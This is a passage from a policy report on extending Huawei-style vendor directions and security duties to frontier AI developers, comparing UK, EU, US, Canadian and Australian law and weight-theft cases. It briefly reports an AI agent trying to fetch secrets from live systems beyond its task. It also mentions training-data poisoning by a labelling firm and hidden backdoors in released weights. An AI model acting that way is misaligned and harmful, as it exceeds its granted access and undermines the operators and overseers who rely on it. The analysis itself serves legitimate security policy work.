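The most serious criticism is that the UK banned Huawei because of American policy, not because of anything it had learned about the company. The timing supports this. In January 2020 the government already had two years of critical reports from the evaluation centre and knew about China's intelligence law, but it still let Huawei supply up to 35% of access networks. Six months later it ordered Huawei's complete removal from 5G, and a minister said the decision came "following the introduction of further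 US sanctions", according to Parallel Parliament's *Telecommunications* (2020). Two of the direction's 12 requirements define forbidden equipment by reference to the American rule, and the list of Huawei companies in the designation notice comes from a US government sanctions list.

The government replies that its tolerance of Huawei depended on being able to inspect the equipment, and that the sanctions pushed Huawei towards components that nobody in Britain had tested. On this view, the UK was responding to a security problem that American policy had created, rather than following American policy for its own sake.

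That reply works well for new equipment. It is weaker for masts that operators had already built with pre-sanctions chips, which the centre had been able to study. Ministers argued that by the end of 2027 there would no longer be enough spare parts of a high enough standard for these masts. This was a reasonable forecast, but Huawei complained that the government had produced no evidence that the sanctions had made its products less reliable. The direction says only that they "may have" done so.

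The rules for fixed broadband also suggest that Huawei's links to China were not enough on their own to require its removal from 5G. Huawei can keep up to 35% of full-fibre access networks with no end date, although its ownership and its exposure to Chinese law are the same there as in 5G. Ministers said that the risk was more manageable in fibre and that there were fewer alternative suppliers.

The US sanctions therefore probably explain why the government changed its mind in July 2020, and pressure from its own MPs helps explain why it went as far as complete removal. The British evidence supports the strict limits on Huawei that the government had already imposed in January, but it does not show that the UK would have banned the company from 5G without US action.

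## Vendor directions applied to AI developers

A designated vendor direction restricts a company's choice of suppliers, so applying one to a frontier AI developer requires knowing what the developer buys and from whom. The legal tests would be easy to meet for a supplier that took orders from a hostile government, but few of a developer's important suppliers do.

### What a developer buys

| Supplier | Who might be suspect | Access to weights or training | What removal would mean |
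|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | A maker of parts inside the server | The hardware handles the weights while the model trains and runs | Replacing parts; without the main chips, training stops |
| Cloud hosts | A host that a hostile government could give orders to | Physical control of the machines that hold the weights | Moving to another host with enough spare chips |
| Data-labelling firms | A subcontractor whose owners nobody has checked | No access to weights, but it writes or grades examples the model learns from | Ending the contract and rechecking old work |
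| Software components | A volunteer or company that maintains free software | The code runs on the machines that hold the weights | Replacing the code |
| Outside testers | A firm with foreign owners or staff | Usually the same interface as customers, sometimes more | Ending the contract |
| Contractors | An IT support or staffing firm | Whatever its workers' accounts allow | Closing the accounts and replacing the workers |
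| Investors | A foreign state's investment fund | None by right, though it may see confidential plans | Nothing to remove |

Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips in California, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. British ministers have no obvious reason to designate either company, and most developers could not train a frontier model without them. Suppliers of smaller parts are more plausible targets. Zhongji Innolight, a Chinese company, is one of the largest makers of optical transceivers, the plug-in devices that link servers in AI data centres. An attacker would find it hard to send model weights out of an isolated network through a tampered transceiver, but could use one to disrupt a training run. An engineer can unplug a transceiver in seconds, but a developer might wait months for bulk replacements.

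It is also hard to know what is inside a server. The US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, has begun to refuse devices because of the chips inside them, and has barred two products with chips from Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon. According to The Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026), manufacturers have no central list of the companies whose parts trigger the ban. A direction that covered components would need such a list.

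For an AI developer, the closest match to Huawei is a cloud host, because it controls the machines and could receive secret orders from its government. OpenAI plans to use a large data centre that G42, an Abu Dhabi company, is building in Abu Dhabi. G42 said in 2023 that it was phasing out Chinese hardware, which reassured its American partners, so commercial and US pressure had much the same effect as a direction. Removing an untrustworthy host would achieve less than removing Huawei, because a host that has already copied the model weights keeps them, while Huawei loses its access through a mast once the operator takes it down.

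If a data-labelling firm had planted misleading examples in a developer's training data on a government's behalf, banning the firm would prevent new ones, but the old ones would already have shaped the model. The developer might have to find them and train the model again.

Free software often has no vendor to designate. In 2024 an engineer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool included in many versions of the Linux operating system. Someone using the name Jia Tan had added it after spending about two years winning the maintainer's trust. Ministers could not have named that person in advance, and banning XZ Utils would have punished the project that had been attacked.

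Limiting testers' and contractors' access is more useful than removing them. The direction on Huawei already contains some limits of this kind, but for AI developers they belong in a code of practice, because a developer should supervise any outsider who can access its model weights, whatever country they come from.

The vendor powers do not cover investors, because investors supply no product. State funds from the Gulf have invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, and if ministers worried about such a stake, they would have to use their separate powers over investment.

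### The thief is seldom a supplier

Removing Huawei's equipment from British networks ended the company's legitimate access to them. The people most likely to steal from an AI developer are intruders, whose access does not depend on a contract, and employees.

The clearest recent case involves Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer who founded a Chinese AI company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. A US court found him guilty in January 2026 of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit two Chinese companies, although his conviction was partly overturned in August, according to The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026). A ban on Chinese suppliers would not have applied to him, because he was Google's employee and sold it nothing. In October the US State Department sanctioned his company, three related entities and a venture capital firm that had funded the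 company. The sanctions may deter people from paying for stolen research, but they came long after the theft.

A vendor direction controls what a company buys, so it could not stop an AI developer from selling to rivals that train on its model's answers. In September 2026 three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused Chinese companies of training on American models' answers on an industrial scale, probably with their government's knowledge. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* lists the six companies the agencies named: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI.

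An order to refuse named customers would be more suitable, but those customers could probably evade it. TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* reported that Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab had documented resellers offering access to Anthropic's Claude models on Chinese marketplaces for as little as a tenth of the official price. A named company could buy through one of these resellers, and the developer would see only the reseller's accounts.

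A vendor power would therefore protect AI developers mainly against sabotage by a supplier or by a hosting provider acting on a foreign government's orders. Both dangers are real, but a developer that stopped using every suspect supplier would still be exposed to most of the methods RAND lists for stealing model weights.

### When the AI model is the product

Ministers could also direct other companies to stop using an AI developer's model. The developer would then be in Huawei's position, and the feared harm would be spying on the model's users or tampering with their systems.

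Under a 2018 US law on federal purchasing, a council of agencies can recommend that the government stop buying from a supplier. The supplier has 30 days to respond and can later appeal to a federal court, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG*. The first order, in September 2025, was against a Swiss cyber security company, so the law is not limited to suppliers from hostile countries.

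The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued an order against DeepSeek under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) on 24 July 2026 and published it on 20 October. Civilian agencies must stop buying DeepSeek products and remove any they have, along with third-party products built using DeepSeek's technology. Many contractors that find DeepSeek in their work for those agencies have three business days to report it, according to The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). The Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence also issued orders, but Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) notes that the civilian order covers more products.

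Several other governments have restricted Chinese models:

| Place | Restriction | Who it affects |
|---|---|---|
| United States | DeepSeek excluded and removed, 2026 | Federal agencies and their contractors |
| Taiwan | All Chinese-developed AI banned, by November 2025 | Government agencies |
| South Korea | DeepSeek blocked by three ministries, February 2025 | Staff of the foreign, trade and defence ministries |
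| Australia | DeepSeek banned | Government systems |
| Italy | DeepSeek's app blocked by the privacy regulator, by February 2025 | The public |
| UK | No ban on a named model; departments approve each tool | Ministers and officials |

None of these appears to order a private telecoms or energy company to remove a foreign model from its own systems. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) reports that American businesses may still use DeepSeek, and that many have turned to Chinese models because they are cheap. Engadget's *CNBC* casts doubt on whether Washington could impose a general ban, partly because restricting open-source models might breach constitutional free speech protections. The US government has also been reluctant to provoke China. An interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek to a trade blacklist in 2025, but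 the government had not done so by June 2026, according to Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek*.

Britain has taken a milder approach. In February 2025 officials warned people about the risks to their data but did not ban DeepSeek, according to Claims Journal's *UK Warns DeepSeek Users of Data Risks But Won’t Ban It Yet* (2025). In an answer that December, republished as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Narayan said that consumers and businesses should choose the system that suits them and consider whether they trust whoever hosts it.

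Inside government, the rule depends on the tool, not its country of origin. In June 2026 the business department said that it did not routinely permit publicly available AI tools, including ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek (Parallel Parliament's *Department for Business and Trade* (2026)). A list of approved tools has a clear advantage over a list of banned ones because officials don't need to recognise a Chinese model sold under another name.

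### Removing a model that anyone can copy

The Act's vendor powers already appear wide enough to restrict the use of an AI developer's models in telecoms networks. Ministers could make the same argument about DeepSeek and China's intelligence law that they made about Huawei, and then order the large operators not to use DeepSeek's models to run their networks. A direction would probably not cover a marketing employee who used a chatbot to write an advert, because the powers concern the provision of networks and services.

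Enforcing the order would be harder than it was with Huawei. An inspector can find a radio unit on a mast and read the maker's name, but DeepSeek publishes its weights, so a software company can download them, retrain them and sell the result under its own brand. DeepSeek has also released versions of Meta's Llama that it retrained on its own model's answers. It is unclear whether those are American or Chinese products, or whether a British company that retrained Llama on DeepSeek's answers would be selling DeepSeek's technology. Gabrielle Hempel, a security strategist quoted in ITPro's *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, said the breadth of the American wording raised questions about where software comes from and how buyers can check.

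The security risks also differ when a company runs the model itself. Much of DHS's reasoning concerns data that DeepSeek stores on servers in China, where the authorities can demand it. An operator that ran the downloaded weights on its own isolated computers would send nothing to China, but it would still face the risk of a hidden backdoor, which testers may not find. A sensible direction would ban the hosted service and set conditions for local copies, as the Huawei direction does for equipment that operators may keep.

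In August 2026 the government proposed amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would extend vendor powers beyond telecoms. Ministers could order companies in energy, water, transport, health, data centres and other digital services to stop using a supplier's products. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) reported that ministers would not have to name the supplier publicly or send it a copy of the order. The Bill was still before Parliament in October, when the government tabled a further amendment on AI-related cyber incidents.

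If Parliament passes these powers, ministers could presumably use them against an AI model. Keeping such a direction secret would be a mistake. Huawei's designation was public, so companies that had received no direction could still act on the warning. If ministers secretly told one water company to remove a model, a hospital might install it the next week. The supplier would also have no chance to correct a factual error. Lord Holmes, a member of the House of Lords, criticised the proposals as "a parallel high-risk vendor regime", according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*.

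These powers would do little to reduce Britain's largest dependence, which is on American models. In a written answer reported by the UK Defence Journal, the defence minister Luke Pollard said that companies outside the UK develop much of the most advanced AI and that this concentration could threaten national security. Engadget cited a report that Anthropic had suspended two of its models at the US government's request. A British hospital or bank that relied on such a model could lose it without anyone in Britain having a say. Read literally, the Act's test of whether a government could order a supplier to act against British interests applies to American companies too. But designating an American company would only cause the loss of service that ministers feared to happen sooner, so ministers would do better to ensure that essential services could switch to another model.

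### Canada's broader power

Canada's Bill C-8, passed in June 2026, gives ministers more than a power over vendors. Like the UK Act, it lets them forbid telecoms providers to use a named supplier's products and order them to remove any they already have. According to an article by the law firm Dentons on Mondaq, it also lets them order providers to write security plans, assess their weaknesses and meet specified standards. Ministers can also control whom providers serve. The government must have reasonable grounds to believe an order is necessary to protect the telecoms system from threats, whether or not a supplier is involved.

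A law like Canada's would suit AI developers better. Suppose the NCSC learned that a foreign intelligence service had found a way into a remote-access program that several developers used. Under such a law, a minister could order all of them to disconnect the program from machines holding model weights. Under the UK Act, Ofcom could order a company to take interim steps only if it had reason to believe the company was in breach, and a new Code takes months. Ministers could use the vendor powers only by designating the program's maker as a threat to national security, even though the only problem might be a bug in its software.

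The power over customers would be useful too. Ministers could order developers to close the accounts of companies copying their models, and to look for resellers acting for those companies. Some of the companies would still get access, but every developer would have to try to stop them.

A weakness of Canada's telecoms powers is that they impose no requirements until a minister issues an order. A second part of the law, not in force as of June 2026, would impose standing duties to run a security programme and report incidents, with penalties of up to CA$15 million per violation. *An Act respecting cyber security* (Parliament of Canada, 2026) lists six vital services, including telecoms, banking and nuclear energy but not AI, and its list of covered operators was blank. The telecoms part came into force at once, but its maximum penalty for a company's first violation is CA$10 million (about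 £5 million), far too little to worry a frontier AI developer.

This power also needs limits. A minister who could order any security measure might order one that gave British agencies easier access to a developer's systems, which was the issue in the dispute over Apple's encryption. A UK law should allow only orders that make those systems harder to break into. It should also give the developer a quick appeal and require ministers to confirm or drop an urgent order within a fixed period.

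Britain may be moving towards the Canadian form. ITPro's *UK gov floats new essential services measures* reported that directions under the amended Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could require extra security measures as well as the withdrawal of a supplier's products. The powers would cover data centres, so ministers might be able to require tighter security at a British site that stored a model's weights, even if they had no power over the company that trained the model.

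## Security law that already reaches AI developers, and other routes

As of December 2026, no British law specifically requires a frontier AI developer to protect its model weights from a foreign state. Some laws protect the personal data a developer holds or services that might depend on AI, and one controls who may buy an AI company. The European Union has a duty that covers the models themselves, while California, New York and Illinois mainly require developers to publish their plans.

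### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The Bill amends the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018. Those regulations require operators in energy, transport, water and health, and some digital companies such as cloud providers, to take appropriate and proportionate security measures and report serious incidents. The Bill entered the House of Lords on 25 June 2026, according to Compliance Hub (2026). The Lords added a clause on AI agents, and MPs then debated the amended Bill. At the end of November the government still planned to pass it, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026), so it was probably in its last stage but not yet law.

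Compliance Hub expects the Bill to have little practical effect until about 2028, because ministers must first consult and write secondary legislation. The telecoms duties took effect less than 11 months after Royal Assent.

The long title of the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* limits it to systems "used or relied on in connection with the carrying on of essential activities". Training an AI model is not on the list of those activities, but the rules could still cover a developer for some other part of its business.

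| Category | Who it covers | How a frontier AI developer might fit | What the duty mainly protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Sites of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 if the owner uses the site only for itself | It runs its own large site in the UK | The building, its power and cooling, and the systems that control them |
| Managed service providers | Medium and large firms that run other organisations' IT | Its agents manage customers' computers under contract | The service to those customers |
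| Cloud providers (already covered) | Companies that rent out shared computing resources | It sells access to its models over the internet | Continuity of the service |
| Critical suppliers | Suppliers whose compromise could disrupt the economy or society, once a regulator designates them | A hospital or power company depends on its model | The essential service that uses the model |

Any British site big enough to train a frontier model would far exceed the data centre thresholds. Ofcom would be the regulator, and Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* notes that a foreign operator would also have duties if it delivers the service in the UK. A company that rents out data centre space controls the doors, power supply and cooling, but the tenant usually controls its own servers. A thief could therefore log in to those servers with a stolen password even if the landlord had complied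 fully with the Bill.

Designation as a critical supplier would bring an AI developer closer to a real security duty. But a regulator would designate the company because a hospital or power station needs its product, and that reason probably would not cover an unreleased model.

The Bill does improve on the *Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021* in some ways that matter for AI. Companies would have to notify regulators of incidents within 24 hours and report fully within 72. According to Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, the reporting duty would go beyond incidents that have already caused material harm. The maximum fine for a serious breach would be £17 million or 4% of global turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer earning £20 billion worldwide and £500 million in Britain, the Bill would allow a fine of £800 million, while the telecoms formula, which counts only British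 business, would allow £50 million. A laboratory with no revenue could still be fined up to £17 million.

Clause 43 of the bill, in the version a Commons committee debated, would also let ministers direct regulated organisations on national security grounds. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026) records that Ben Spencer, for the Conservatives, had asked whether someone in Parliament could scrutinise directions that the government had redacted. The minister said yes, but Spencer raised the question again on a point of order two weeks later. The government's later amendments went further. Mondaq reported Lord Holmes's warning that ministers could set up a referral scheme, under which companies might have to send technology contracts to the Cabinet Office for security clearance before signing them.

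None of this lets ministers give orders to an AI developer that the Bill does not otherwise regulate.

### The clause on AI agents

The government tabled its AI amendment on 19 October 2026. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and stop them recurring, and that consultation and secondary legislation will follow.

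Commentators disagree about how far the clause reaches. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and impose sanctions if they refused. On Smith's reading, the clause could cover a developer because an energy company or data centre used its model, or even a product built on weights it had published. Miller, in *Cyber security*, an opinion piece for the radio station LBC, describes a much narrower power to gather information when an incident follows a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When the Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, he said he might have to write to her.

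Miller's reading fits the government's description better. Smith wrote before the Lords had debated the clause, and was pointing out how much discretion it might allow. That concern is reasonable, because much depends on regulations that nobody has written yet. But even on Smith's reading, the clause deals with harm that an AI system does to essential services, and a developer whose weights were stolen by a foreign intelligence service would not obviously have caused such harm.

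The same limit applies to near misses. In October, Narayan told Parliament that the government was considering how organisations could identify and report near misses (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). Miller, whose company found one of its own agents trying to fetch secrets from live systems, says that reporting such an event would be voluntary under the amended Bill.

### AI as a threat to networks

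Ofcom's letters of April 2026 about Claude Mythos Preview illustrate how British regulators currently see frontier AI. Ofcom wrote to telecoms providers and to the operators of essential services that it supervises under the 2018 regulations. *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* (Black, 2026) warned those operators about the model's cyber abilities and pointed them to the NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework. The nearly identical letter to telecoms providers, which ISPreview published, pointed to the telecoms Code of Practice instead.

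Neither letter mentions how well the model itself is protected. Ofcom has no power over Anthropic's security, so it could hardly have made demands of the company. But if a foreign state stole the weights of such a model, every recipient would face the danger Ofcom described, with the developer's restrictions removed. Ofcom could then only tell phone companies to strengthen their defences again.

The government has mostly followed the same pattern. In the October statement, Narayan reported that two pilot programmes had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in government code across 18 departments, and promised a plan for incidents in which agents cause serious harm. These are sensible measures to protect the public sector from AI. An attack on the Department for Work and Pensions in late November probably strengthened that priority. It disrupted online services, and the Prime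 Minister said it appeared to have involved AI tools. The October statement does not require developers to guard their models.

### Data protection and investment screening

Data protection law already imposes security duties on AI developers. Under the UK GDPR, a company that handles personal data must protect it with appropriate technical and organisational measures, and the maximum fine is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. Chatbot conversations contain a lot of personal data, so the law protects them. It protects model weights only to the extent that they contain personal data, and whether they do is contested. It does not require developers to protect a training method that reveals no personal data.

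The National Security Act 2023 makes it a crime to steal trade secrets for a foreign power, with a maximum sentence of 14 years. The offence may deter an employee in London, but it would hardly deter a hacker in another country, and it places no duty on the developer.

Investment screening controls who can legally acquire a developer. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, a buyer must notify the government before acquiring more than 25% of the shares or votes in a company in any of 17 sensitive sectors, including AI. The original regulations defined the AI sector to cover companies using AI to identify or track people and objects, for advanced robotics, or for cyber security. A frontier developer would probably be covered, since its models can do much of this work.

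Ministers can also examine purchases of assets, including algorithms and source code. In 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a company in Beijing. They could presumably stop a British developer from selling its model weights to a foreign buyer, or approve an investment only if the developer tightened its security. This is the only existing British power that could impose security conditions on an AI developer specifically to protect its technology from a foreign state.

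But the power depends on a transaction. A developer that raises money in small stakes may never trigger it, although ministers can sometimes examine a smaller stake that gives the investor material influence. Espionage that involves no transaction would not trigger it. The conditions would also depend on who invested in each company, so two laboratories with equally dangerous models could have quite different obligations.

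### The government's position on an AI bill

In the King's Speech of July 2024, the government promised to seek "appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful AI models. More than two years later it has published no such bill. In his October statement, Narayan mentioned changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill but no separate law for frontier AI. Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats* reports that in a speech the same day he said "We will legislate wherever necessary" and urged companies to avoid releasing systems whose risks they could not control.

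The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, has concentrated on international agreement. He told senior MPs on 30 November that he wanted countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* lists his four aims. One, which includes keeping AI "out of the hands of bad actors", comes closest to a commitment on stolen weights. The others concern human control, openness about risks and independent checks on developers.

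This could change quickly. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reported that Burnham read MPs a letter in which the AI Security Institute said it believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Burnham has also created a Cabinet committee on AI. But a government worried about losing control of models may well legislate on testing and release before it addresses the theft of weights.

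### What the EU demands

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the largest models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. According to the Act's preamble, this protection should take account of model theft, accidental leaks and unauthorised access, and could include securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets. Of the laws in force, this is the closest to the duty a British Act might impose.

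The duty took effect in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce it, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can demand documents and explanations, evaluate a model, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. Its early requests to developers have covered their security practices. It has not announced a fine under these powers, but they are only four months old.

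"Adequate" leaves open which attackers a developer must be able to stop. The EU's code of practice lets a developer leave foreign states out of its security goal unless it expects them to attack. The Commission could still decide that a developer of a very capable model should expect such attacks. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, but the duty in the AI Act still applies to it, which is an advantage over a purely voluntary code.

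The EU duty also attaches to models that companies place on the European market, so it is unclear how far it covers models that developers use only internally. The Commission's powers mainly cover access to documents and technical access to the model. They do not appear to include anything like Ofcom's power to enter a provider's premises and watch staff at work, which makes them poorly suited to enforcing a duty that covers physical infrastructure.

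Google DeepMind is based in London but sells its models in the EU, so EU law already requires it to protect them. British law does not.

### What the American laws demand

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders. The duty to follow the framework makes this more than a disclosure law, but each developer writes its own framework and can choose how strong an attacker to prepare for. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is also small for a company with revenue above $500 million.

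SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, including theft of a model's weights if it results in death or injury. A theft that has not yet hurt anyone apparently does not count, so the state might learn of it only after the thief has used the model. The telecoms reporting rule has a similar weakness because it depends on disruption to the service.

New York's legislature first passed a stricter RAISE Act, which would have required developers to report theft of weights if it showed an increased risk of critical harm. The governor then secured amendments that brought the law closer to California's. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois law also relies mainly on what developers disclose.

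The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is weaker still, because it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The auditor might well look at security.

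An earlier promise was more specific about weights. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, co-hosted by the UK and South Korea, 16 companies agreed to invest in protecting their unreleased weights from hackers and insiders. The agreement set no minimum standard and no penalty.

| Law or agreement | What it asks of developers on security | Does it demand security against states? | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
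| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Secure any essential service they provide or supply | No: AI development itself is outside it | Once in force |
| UK investment screening | Whatever ministers attach to a particular deal | It can, deal by deal | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Adequate protection of the largest models and their infrastructure | Not expressly | Yes |
| California, New York and Illinois | Mainly publish security plans and report incidents | No: the developer chooses its standard | Yes; New York from January 2027 |
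| White House accord | Internal controls and an outside auditor | No | No |
| Seoul commitments | Invest in protecting unreleased weights | No attackers named, beyond insiders | No |

### Australia's single infrastructure law

Australia first passed a security law specific to telecoms and later merged it into a general one. From September 2018, its telecoms companies had to do their best to protect their networks from unauthorised access and interference, and had to tell the government about planned changes that might weaken security. The government used the duty to protect networks to keep Huawei out of 5G without naming the company, telling operators in August 2018 that using suppliers likely to take orders from a foreign government might put them in breach. Britain needed a designation notice and a direction to do the same.

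Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 originally covered electricity, gas, water and ports. Parliament widened it to 11 sectors in 2021. In November 2024 Parliament passed amendments that moved the telecoms security duties into it from a separate law, and the change took effect in April 2025. Operators could then deal with one main security law instead of two.

This is partly a point in favour of general law. A government that already has a working infrastructure law can add a sector without creating new notices, penalties and appeals. Australia's regulator can also see how a failure in one sector affects another, which a telecoms regulator might miss.

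However, the government wrote separate rules for telecoms companies under the general Act rather than simply applying those for ports and power stations. The telecoms rules include a requirement for a written risk management programme. The government had more than six years of experience with the earlier telecoms law, and it was already clear which companies counted as telecoms operators. An AI regime would start without such experience or a settled view of which companies it covered.

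The Australian law also protects things the country depends on. AI development is not one of its 11 sectors, and a developer is likely to come within them only through data storage or another service it provides. Good Ancestors asked Australia to apply its vendor powers to AI in order to protect power and water companies from a bad model. A law based on what the public would lose if a service stopped is hard to apply to the theft of model weights, which interrupts no service.

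### Three routes for the UK

**Extending general cyber law** would take the least work. As introduced, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill lets ministers bring new activities into scope by regulation if they are essential to the economy or to the day-to-day functioning of society. Ministers could perhaps argue that running a model used by thousands of businesses meets this test, but it would be hard to argue that training an unreleased model does. Even if training qualified, the ordinary duties would still be aimed at keeping a service running.

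The Bill also divides supervision between sector regulators. In the Lords, Lord Birt proposed a single Office for Cyber Resilience, and Mondaq reported that the government was resisting the idea. AI developers would therefore need their own regulator within the regime, or would fall under an existing one that knew little about models. Lord Tarassenko proposed amendments on statutory powers for the AI Security Institute, which might have helped with expertise. Lord Clement-Jones proposed a "kill switch" to let the state intervene when a model malfunctioned or someone turned it into a weapon. The government opposed that too, saying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off". Peers repeatedly tried to add AI provisions to a law about essential services, which suggests that it is the wrong law for regulating AI developers.

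**Contracts and voluntary agreements** could start immediately and reach companies abroad. The government could refuse to buy a model unless the developer met RAND's SL3, which aims to stop criminals, corporate spies and insiders. But the government has to keep bargaining. Narayan told Parliament that ministers had spent weeks working with the laboratories and the US government "to retain access" for the AI Security Institute to the most powerful models before release. They succeeded, and the institute was testing Gemini 4 Argon by October. But if Britain has to work that hard just to test a model, it is poorly placed to insist on inspecting a company's staff vetting or server rooms as well.

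**A sector Act** based on the telecoms Act could be written from the start to cover model weights and research whether or not a model has customers, name state attackers as a threat developers must prepare for, and put one regulator in charge. It would take longer than a contract and use parliamentary time on a law for perhaps a dozen companies. It might also lead some developers to release models later in Britain.

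Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that 7% of model releases reached Britain later than the United States or not at all, compared with 11% for the EU. Britain had no law specific to frontier AI, so its 7% must have other causes, such as data protection law or commercial choice. AI regulation might explain the difference between Britain and the EU, but they differ in many other ways. A security duty would be less likely than a testing regime to delay a release, since the developer would have to meet it long before the model was ready to sell.

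Of the three routes, a sector Act seems best for regulating the developers themselves, with contracts in the meantime. The general Bill should continue to protect hospitals and power companies that depend on AI, which it does well, and it should cover the data centres whichever route Parliament chooses. If Britain later wants a single infrastructure law, Australia's example suggests that it can merge the AI rules into that law once a regulator has learned what they need to require.

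## The argument for a telecoms-style Act for AI, premise by premise

A sector Act is worth drafting only if Britain should be imposing security duties on AI developers at all. Nobody appears to have published the whole argument that it should, although security researchers such as Nevo, charities such as Good Ancestors and former employees of the AI companies have each made parts of it. In full, it has five premises:

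1. Foreign states want what AI developers hold.
2. Developers will not protect it well enough unaided.
3. Voluntary promises do not close the gap.
4. A legal duty would improve security and not only produce paperwork.
5. The improvement is worth its cost.

Someone could accept the first three premises and still oppose the Act because they expect regulators only to collect forms, or because they think it would cost too much.

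### 1. Foreign states want what AI developers hold

The best-documented theft was by Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. Over roughly a year he moved more than 500 confidential files to his personal cloud account, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The files described the hardware and software of the data centres where Google trains large models. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

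In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage counts because prosecutors had to show Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, and Chhabria found too little evidence of that (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft convictions stood, and Ding was sentenced to about a year in prison. The Justice Department is appealing against the espionage ruling (Associated Press, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026).

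The ruling depended on what Ding intended between May 2022 and April 2023, but some of the evidence connecting him to the Chinese state comes from later in 2023, when he applied to a government-backed programme that recruits technology specialists. An engineer who steals files for his own benefit and later offers them to a government does the same damage as a spy, but is much harder to convict of espionage.

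| Case | Established | Alleged or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google, 2022–23 | He stole trade secrets about AI data centres | That he meant to benefit the Chinese government |
| Six Chinese AI companies, since late 2024 | Nothing in court | That they trained on American models' answers, probably with Beijing's knowledge |
| Recording device at OpenAI, October 2026 | A criminal charge, no verdict | That an employee planted it; the charge does not mention a foreign state |
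| Spies inside OpenAI and Anthropic | Nothing | One former researcher's estimate |
| Fireworks, an AI infrastructure company, October 2026 | By its own account, criminals stole customer data | No sign of a state |

The largest allegation is that companies copied models through their outputs. The NSA, CISA and FBI estimate in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that the six companies extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) through millions of requests. They accuse Moonshot AI of using answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They also say the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers.

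The agencies have put their names to this, but it is still an accusation, and "likely with Chinese government awareness" is a weaker claim than saying the government ordered it. The agencies also list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train its V3 and R1 models, which looks wrong as written because R1 came out in early 2025 and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until that August. Later updates to DeepSeek's models may explain this. Even if every detail is right, the campaign shows that Chinese companies want what American models can do, but less about what the Chinese state wants.

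The OpenAI case is at an earlier stage. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, a republished Wall Street Journal article, reports that prosecutors charged a Saudi employee with trying to record audio using a device hidden behind a television in a conference room. His lawyer pointed out that he is not charged with stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign government. But states have used insiders at American technology companies before. In 2022 a US jury convicted a former Twitter employee of spying for Saudi Arabia by passing on private information about the kingdom's critics.

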